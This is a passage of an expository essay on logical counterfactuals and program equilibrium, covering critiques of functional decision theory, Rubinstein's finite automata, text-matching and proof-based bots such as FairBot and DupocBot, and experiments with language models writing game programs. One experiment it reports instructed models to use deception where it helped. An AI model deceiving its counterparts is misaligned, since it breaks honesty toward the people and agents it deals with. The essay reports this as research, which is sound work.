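Once we fix a program's text and input, its output is a mathematical fact. If the program returns "C", supposing that it returns "D" is like supposing that 7 + 5 is 13. We could suppose without contradiction that the machine malfunctions or that someone edits the program, but a malfunctioning machine no longer computes the function, and an edited program may compute a different one. The counterfactuals in these theories instead give the same function a different output, so they are counterpossibles, meaning conditionals whose antecedents are impossible.

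Some counterpossibles seem to make sense. Soares and Fallenstein mention the unsolved question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. If they could, much of the encryption on the internet would fail. That claim would still seem sensible if somebody proved that they can't. In classical logic, however, everything follows from a contradiction, so logic alone can't support the claim over its opposite.

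We also need to know what else would change. Suppose the incumbent relies on a forecast that has its own copy of the entrant's calculation:

```
def entrant():
    value = {"In": -1, "Out": 0}
    return max(value, key=value.get)

def forecast():
    return "In" if -1 > 0 else "Out"

def incumbent(entrant_move):
    if forecast() == "In":
        return "Accommodate"
    return "Fight"
```

Both `entrant()` and `forecast()` return "Out". The code doesn't determine what `forecast()` would return if `entrant()` returned "In". We might say that −1 would have to be greater than 0, in which case `forecast()` would also return "In", the incumbent would accommodate, and the entrant would get 1. But then it is unclear how to compare payoffs, since −1 would be better than 0. Or we might change only the output of `entrant()`, in which case `forecast()` would still return "Out", the incumbent would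 fight, and the entrant would get −1.

Soares and Fallenstein describe similar difficulties with logical graphs. An algorithm may appear in another programming language or in disguise, and we would need a way to recognise it. Other programs may be related to it without being copies. In one of their examples, an opponent makes the same choice as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. This calculation is easy because we are given how the opponent's choice depends on the agent's. It is much less clear how to treat an opponent who has only a rough idea of how the agent behaves.

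Soares and Fallenstein said in 2015 that they knew of no formal way to evaluate counterpossibles that was suitable for decision theory, and weren't sure a satisfactory one existed. *Embedded Agency* still listed logical counterfactuals among its open problems four years later.

William MacAskill made a related objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. The calculators run different algorithms if the sign means "negative" in the foreign country, but the same algorithm if it means "positive" there. MacAskill concludes that the physical facts about two machines may not determine whether they compute the same function, yet anyone applying functional decision theory needs to know this before they can work out what an agent should do.

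A defender could reply that the agent only needs to know how closely the machines' outputs depend on each other. We can predict the foreign calculator's display from the ordinary one's, whether or not we say they run the same algorithm. This reply avoids the question of identity, but it still requires an account of how mathematical facts depend on each other, which the logical graph was supposed to provide.

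### Does the theory recommend the right choices?

MacAskill also objects to what the theory recommends. In his best-known case, an agent must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill her if she takes it, and the right box costs $100. A predictor who is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box, and she left a note saying so. If she had predicted the left box, she would have left the bomb out. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, even though the agent can see the bomb.

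Its defenders can answer that almost everyone disposed to take the left box finds no bomb in it and saves $100. This is a good reason to want that disposition before the prediction is made. It is less persuasive to someone looking at the bomb, just as player 2 in the centipede game had little reason to pass once player 1 had already passed.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives another example in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, he might not exist, so it advises him to have them. Schwarz points out that people who follow causal decision theory in this situation will be happier, since they know that they already exist and so choose not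 to have children.

A defender could say that we should also count the people who would never have existed if their fathers had chosen differently. In both Schwarz's example and the bomb case, the disagreement is about whether an agent should treat a fact she already knows as open when she compares her options. A precise theory of counterpossibles would specify what follows from each supposition, but it wouldn't settle this disagreement.

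### Impossible worlds

Philosophers disagree about whether counterpossibles can be false. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson defends Lewis's view that they are all true. If he is right, counterpossibles can't help a program choose.

Others add impossible worlds to Lewis's account. Daniel Nolan, in *Impossible Worlds: A Modest Approach* (1997), discusses Thomas Hobbes, who wrongly believed that he had squared the circle, a construction later proved impossible. It seems true that if Hobbes had secretly managed it, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have. Nolan can explain the difference by saying that in the closest impossible worlds where Hobbes succeeds, the children are much as they actually were.

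Impossible worlds let us suppose that the entrant has another output without everything following from that supposition. But an impossible world need not obey the laws of logic, so `forecast()` may return "In" in one world and "Out" in another, and we still have to decide which world is closer. The answer is obvious in the Hobbes example because the children have nothing to do with his geometry, but the forecast and the entrant are connected, and we disagree about how.

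### Two ways to avoid impossible outputs

Jessica Taylor's *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* tries to do without counterpossibles. She imagines a robot that learns its source code is "A" and then does X. Later it runs "A" and finds that the code always does X in that situation. To say that it could have done Y, the robot would have to suppose that "A" returned something it can't return.

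Under Taylor's first alternative, which she calls *counterfactual nonrealism*, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. Before choosing, the robot can use material conditionals to compare X with Y, as in Bonanno's account of deliberation. Taylor notes that proof-searching agents work roughly this way. A drawback she identifies is that one agent can't easily judge another's choice, because what is open to one may already be settled for the other. Spurious proofs also remain a danger.

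Her second alternative is *policy-dependent source code*. If the robot had done Y after reading its code, that code would have been different, say "B", and the robot would have read "B". Its programmers would then have written "B", so something earlier must also have been different. This supposition changes the past, but it doesn't require any program to return an output that contradicts its code. Taylor argues that this also removes the threat of spurious proofs. A proof that "A" does X doesn't show what would follow from Y, because a robot that did Y wouldn't be running "A".

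This resembles the reading of Ahmed's bets that kept the laws and let the past vary. It also makes the robot's choice depend on what its programmers would otherwise have written, and why. In a comment on *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Demski considers an agent that has learned from repeated experience to go left for 10 instead of right for 5. To evaluate going right, the agent has to imagine a history that produced a program which goes right despite this experience. That history might be very different from the real one, and the reward for going right might be 100 there. The agent could then go right for a reward that doesn't exist in its own world.

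Taylor replies that the alternative is stranger, because if an agent that always maximises its payoff went right, going right would have to be the better choice. She finds it easier to imagine that the agent has a different goal or isn't a maximiser. She acknowledges that her theory is unfinished, but thinks it is more likely to work than one that starts from a contradiction. Demski came to find the approach more plausible, though he still expected it to fail in his example.

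## Does it help if the players choose programs rather than actions?

With Taylor's policy-dependent source code, we suppose that the agent had a different program instead of supposing that its program returned an impossible output. Some game theorists build this into the game itself by having the players choose programs. A deviation is then the choice of another program, and we can find out what it would have earned by running it against the opponent's, without ever supposing that a program returns something its text rules out.

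### Machines with costly states

In Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986), two players each choose a machine to play the prisoner's dilemma forever. Each machine has a finite number of states. Its current state determines its move, and that state and the opponent's move together determine its next state. Players want the highest average payoff per round, but if two machines earn the same average, players prefer the one with fewer states. Rubinstein imagines a tiny maintenance fee for every state, whether or not the machine uses it.

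A machine needs two states to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever:

| State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Friendly** | Cooperate | Friendly | Punishing |
| **Punishing** | Defect | Punishing | Punishing |

If both players choose this machine, they cooperate in every round and average 2. A machine that defected against it would get 3 once and at most 1 in every later round, so it would average no more than 1. The pair would therefore be a Nash equilibrium if players didn't care how many states their machines had. But neither machine ever enters its Punishing state, so each player would prefer a one-state machine that always cooperates, which also averages 2 here. Once one player switches, the other can average 3 by always defecting. Tit-for-tat has the same weakness, because two tit-for-tat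 machines never use the state in which they defect.

We can still feed the two-state machine a defection to see what it would do off-path, so the counterfactual is as well defined as `incumbent("In")` was. But no player wants to keep an extra state for a threat that never has to be carried out. Subgame perfection removes an off-path instruction if it would be a bad one to follow. In Rubinstein's game, players drop even a good instruction if it needs a state of its own. The one-state machine still replies to defection by cooperating, but only as a by-product of what it does on the path.

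Threats can survive if they rely on states that the machine uses anyway. For example, the players can take turns exploiting each other. Both use the machine below, with one starting in Take and the other in Give.

| State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take** | Defect | Give | Take |
| **Give** | Cooperate | Take | Take |

Each player gets 3 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 1.5. If one player always defects, the other's machine stays in Take and the defector averages 1. Always cooperating also averages 1, because the payoffs alternate between 0 and 2. A one-state machine therefore averages less than 1.5. Larger machines can't average more than 1.5 either. Take, the state that punishes a refusal to give, is also the state the machine uses in every second round.

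Rubinstein requires that neither player would want to replace her machine at any stage of the actual play. He proves that the only patterns that can satisfy this are permanent defection and turn-taking in which both players do better than by always defecting. Steady cooperation fails because each player would eventually discard every state of her machine except the cooperating one, and the other could then exploit her.

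Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, analyse ordinary Nash equilibria, in which players compare machines only at the start, and cooperation is possible again. With the payoffs used here, both machines could defect for two rounds and cooperate from then on, starting over whenever the other departs from this pattern. A machine needs three states to average 2 against this one, so none is superfluous at the start. After the second round the two defecting states have no further use, and players who could reconsider then would drop them, which would remove the threat. Rubinstein's stricter requirement therefore excludes this pair of machines.

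The answer can also depend on which machines the players are allowed to choose. In a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, backward induction starts with a player who deviates from cooperation only in the last round. Against an opponent that has cooperated throughout, a machine needs 100 states to do this, because with fewer it would return to an earlier state and keep cooperating. If the rules limit players to smaller machines, they can't deviate this way. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* proves a much more general result, in which limits on size justify cooperation even if the machines can have as many states as there are rounds, or more.

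### Cooperating with an exact copy

Rubinstein's machines react only to moves. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, lets programs read each other's text, which makes cooperation possible in a single round. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to Howard, who published it in 1988, and the formal version to Tennenholtz. In Python, with `PAYOFF` as in the earlier game between copies, it might look like this:

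```
CLIQUE = """
def move(own, other):
    return "C" if other == own else "D"
"""
DEFECT = """
def move(own, other):
    return "D"
"""

def run(own, other):
    space = {}
    exec(own, space)
    return space["move"](own, other)

def play(first, second):
    return PAYOFF[run(first, second), run(second, first)]
```

`CLIQUE` cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. `play(CLIQUE, CLIQUE)` returns 2. If a player submits any other text, `CLIQUE` defects against her, so she gets 1 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 2, so the pair is an equilibrium.

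In general, a set of programs *p* is a program equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every other program *p*′ᵢ that she could submit,

*U*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ, *p*₋ᵢ) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*′ᵢ, *p*₋ᵢ)

where *U*ᵢ is her payoff when the programs run. This is the definition of Nash equilibrium with programs in place of strategies, so it still assumes independence. The other player's text stays the same when she changes hers, but its output may not. Earlier, editing one of two copies so that it defected earned that copy 3, because the other copy couldn't see the edit. Here the other copy reads the new text and defects too.

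Conditional commitments also exist outside computing. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes program equilibrium as a sophisticated kind of conditional delegation and gives price-matching promises and legal contracts as other examples of conditional commitments.

Tennenholtz proves that the same device works in many games besides the prisoner's dilemma. Each player has a threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she replies as well as she can. If the players' strategies can produce payoffs that give everyone at least her threat point, then some program equilibrium has those payoffs. The programs carry out those strategies if all their texts match. If one text differs, the other programs hold its owner to her threat point.

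These comparisons are well defined only if we specify which programs a player may submit and ensure that those programs return a move. If a player could deviate to a program that runs forever, the game would have no outcome and the payoff from that deviation would be undefined. Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, so every program halts, and assigns a very low payoff to a player who submits a faulty program.

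The equilibrium is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the text-matching program would defect against a version of itself that differed only by a comment. And `DEFECT` against `DEFECT` is still an equilibrium, so programs that can read each other need not cooperate.

### Proofs instead of matching texts

A comment in the opponent's code would not affect a program that analysed what the opponent does. FairBot, the simplest such program in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

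Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it first proves that the other will. The reason is Löb's theorem, which also produced the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. If there is a proof that both cooperate, both searches find it and they do cooperate. This conditional is provable in arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem it is also provable that both cooperate, and both searches succeed. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that this works even if the programs search only for proofs up to some length *k*, provided *k* is large enough.

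FairBot cooperates only if it proves that its opponent will cooperate. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates, so FairBot never gets 0. Against FairBot, an opponent gets at most 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so two FairBots are in equilibrium.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settle what happens when the length-limited version, DupocBot, meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. This was an open problem, and the solution is short:

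1. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects.
2. If we exchange "cooperate" and "defect" throughout, each program becomes the other, and a proof for one search becomes an equally long proof for the other. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect, although DupocBot had proved that it would cooperate. A sound proof system rules this out.
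4. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other results with Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines.

### Running the opponent

It may be impractical to prove anything about an opponent as complicated as a large neural network. A program could run its opponent instead, but if two programs begin by running each other, neither finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with an occasional unconditional move:

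```
def grounded(other):
    if random() < 0.1:
        return "C"
    return other(grounded)
```

When this program plays against itself, each call either cooperates or starts another call. The chain ends after ten calls on average, and the last call's "C" passes back up to the first. Against a program that cooperates with it with probability *q*, `grounded` cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9*q*. The opponent's expected payoff is 1.2 + 0.8*q*, which reaches its maximum of 2 when *q* = 1, so no program does better against `grounded` than one that always cooperates with it.

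`grounded` uses chance, but we can treat it as deterministic by counting the random numbers as part of its input, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) does. Asking what it would have done with different random numbers is then asking what it would have done with a different input.

Cooper and colleagues extend the method to more players. If each of three programs ran both of the others, every call would start 1.8 new calls on average, and the process might never end. If each program instead ran one opponent chosen at random, the process would end, but a program might be unable to determine which player to punish. If a simulated player 2 defects, it may be punishing player 3 for defecting in a simulation that player 2 ran.

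Cooper and colleagues' solution gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already taken place. Each program simulates everyone, including itself, in those earlier rounds by removing numbers from the start of the sequence, then responds to the whole history. Each level of simulation has fewer rounds left to simulate, so the process ends. With a shared sequence, such programs can achieve any payoffs that the players can jointly produce and that give each of them more than her threat point. The paper also proves that, without a shared sequence, simulation can't achieve all the outcomes that programs can achieve by checking whether their texts match.

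### Experiments

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read and write programs of this kind. For the reading test, they took 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84 per cent after they also scrambled all the remaining names. Programs that used chance were harder to predict.

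Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, the programs played ten rounds of the base game, and each model saw its opponent's previous program before writing its own next one. They repeated the experiment ten times with models told to maximise their payoff, to maximise it without exploiting anyone (the cooperative models), or to use deception where it helped. All three kinds earned most against the cooperative models, and the deceptive models did not do substantially better than their opponents.

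In the prisoner's dilemma, the models moved towards simple programs like tit-for-tat. The programs analysed their opponent's text much more in the first stage than afterwards, although the models kept adapting to the programs they had seen. Much of the cooperation therefore came from reacting to earlier moves, which players can do without reading code. The results don't show that the models found Tennenholtz's kind of equilibrium.

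Duclaux and colleagues ran a more direct test with a fixed set of eight programs, including DupocBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives 0 and a lone cooperator gets −1. The equilibria fall into three groups. In the first group, players always cooperate, and in the second, they always defect. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which players choose among three programs at random and cooperate with each other in 11 out of 18 games. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot at least one time in nine.

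They also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. From random starting mixtures, every population reached full cooperation. The outcomes of a few pairings depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs. If the answer is the opposite of the one they assumed, 95.9 per cent of populations reach full cooperation.

In another set of simulations, the programs had only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. When programs cooperated only if they were at least 80 per cent sure of facing a suitable opponent, no population reached full cooperation at a transparency of 0.47, and all of them did at 0.48. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

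They prove a result that explains why players need some information about each other's programs. Suppose each player can always make her program return any move she likes without changing what her opponent observes about it. Then the program equilibria in which nobody randomises have exactly the same outcomes as the original game's equilibria in which nobody randomises. A player who changes her program undetected changes only her own move, so a defector earns 3 again.

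### Asking about a move that the text rules out

Programs that read each other create a new difficulty in games with several moves. Suppose player 2 in the centipede game receives player 1's text as well as her first move. Her text is the earlier program that returns "Take" at every turn. To find his off-path reply, we have to call

```
player_2(text_of_player_1, "Pass")
```

The call runs, but its input can't occur if player 1's machine works correctly, because this text never passes. Earlier counterfactuals about inputs were harmless because a program could receive a different input without anything else having to change, but this input contradicts itself. If player 2's program searches for proofs and assumes both that it has the right text and that the text produced the move, it can use the contradiction to prove that passing is worth any amount.

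The program must drop one of those assumptions, and its best reply depends on which one it drops. Reading the code makes the pass more surprising but doesn't explain it, so Player 2 has to judge whether the pass was an isolated error or came from a different program, just as he did before he could read any code.

We could avoid the contradiction by giving player 2's program only the text of player 1's program and letting it work out the moves. But then "what would player 2 have done if player 1 had passed?" may have no single answer, because many programs pass at the first move and player 2's program can respond differently to each. It might take against a program that passes and then takes, and pass against one that always passes. If it checks for an exact text, even adding a comment to player 1's code could change its response. To answer the question, we would have to specify which program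 player 1 would have submitted, and her move alone doesn't determine that.

Some questions about unplayed games are consistent but hard for a program to answer. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* includes a program called PrudentBot, which checks whether its opponent would defect against a program that always defects, so that it can avoid cooperating with opponents that cooperate with everyone. If the opponent searches for proofs, PrudentBot must show that the opponent's search would fail. Peano arithmetic can't prove this without assuming its own consistency, so PrudentBot uses a stronger system for this check.

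A limit on proof length makes the problem worse. One of Duclaux and colleagues' programs, CupodTrollBot, searches for a proof that its opponent's text is exactly CupodBot's and defects only if it finds one. Against DupocBot the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the search failed, and nobody yet knows whether one exists. The programs' texts determine whether DupocBot cooperates and gets 2 or defects and gets 3, and a long enough computation would reveal which.

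### Who chooses the program?

Replacing actions with programs also moves the original question up a level. Somebody has to choose the program, and that may be another deterministic program:

```
def chooser():
    return CLIQUE
```

`chooser()` always returns `CLIQUE`, so supposing it had returned `DEFECT` is a counterfactual about its output, as in the entrant's case. Rubinstein acknowledges that the option of replacing a machine "is not modelled as a part of the game". That option appears only in the test for a solution.

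We can still calculate what `DEFECT` would have earned, because `play` takes programs as inputs, and `play(DEFECT, CLIQUE)` returns 1 whoever or whatever chose the programs. This is the method from the section before last, except that we disconnect the chooser instead of the player. We can use it to find which program is better against a given opponent, but not to explain how the chooser could have submitted that program.

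The dispute about copies can also come back if both players' programs are chosen by copies of `chooser`. At (`CLIQUE`, `CLIQUE`), the dispute doesn't matter. If only one chooser had returned something else, its player would have got at most 1. If both had returned the same alternative, each player would have got at most the 2 they actually got. At (`DEFECT`, `DEFECT`), however, changing only one program can't earn its player more than 1, but changing both to `CLIQUE` would earn each player 2. Whether a chooser made a mistake by returning `DEFECT` again depends on whether we hold the other's choice fixed.

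One reply is that the choice usually belongs to somebody outside the game. Tennenholtz's players are programmers, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could model people who design AI agents to act for them. A designer can run several candidate programs against likely opponents before submitting one. The candidates exist and the test results are facts, so she doesn't need to suppose that any program does anything other than what its code specifies. Even if she is deterministic too, her comparison of the programs is sound as long as the tests resemble the real game.

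Selection can do the same work without a designer. Suppose a population contains a share *x* of `CLIQUE` programs, the rest are `DEFECT`, and pairs meet at random. On average `CLIQUE` earns 2*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + *x*, while `DEFECT` earns 1. If one program in ten is `CLIQUE`, it earns 1.1 and becomes more common. Both figures are averages over games that programs actually played. The standard model of this process, which both experiments used, says that the share *x*ᵢ of program *i* changes at the rate

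d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*π*ᵢ − *π̄*)

where *π*ᵢ is its average payoff and *π̄* is the average for the whole population. Nothing in the equation refers to what a program would have earned by acting differently.

This shows only that one kind of program earns more than another in a given population. To conclude that a particular `DEFECT` program would have done better as `CLIQUE`, we still have to assume that it would have met similar opponents. We also can't use selection to compare a program with alternatives that never appear in the population.

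It also doesn't reliably improve what programs would do off-path. Most of Duclaux and colleagues' simulated populations ended as mixtures of DupocBot, a version of tit-for-tat and a program that always cooperates. These programs all cooperate with one another, so they earn the same and selection doesn't favor any of them. They differ in what they would do against a program that always defects, but by then no such programs remain. If a few defectors kept arriving, these unused instructions would affect payoffs, as they do with Selten's trembles. With the payoffs of the earlier sections, the unconditional cooperators would get 0 against a defector and the other two would get 1.
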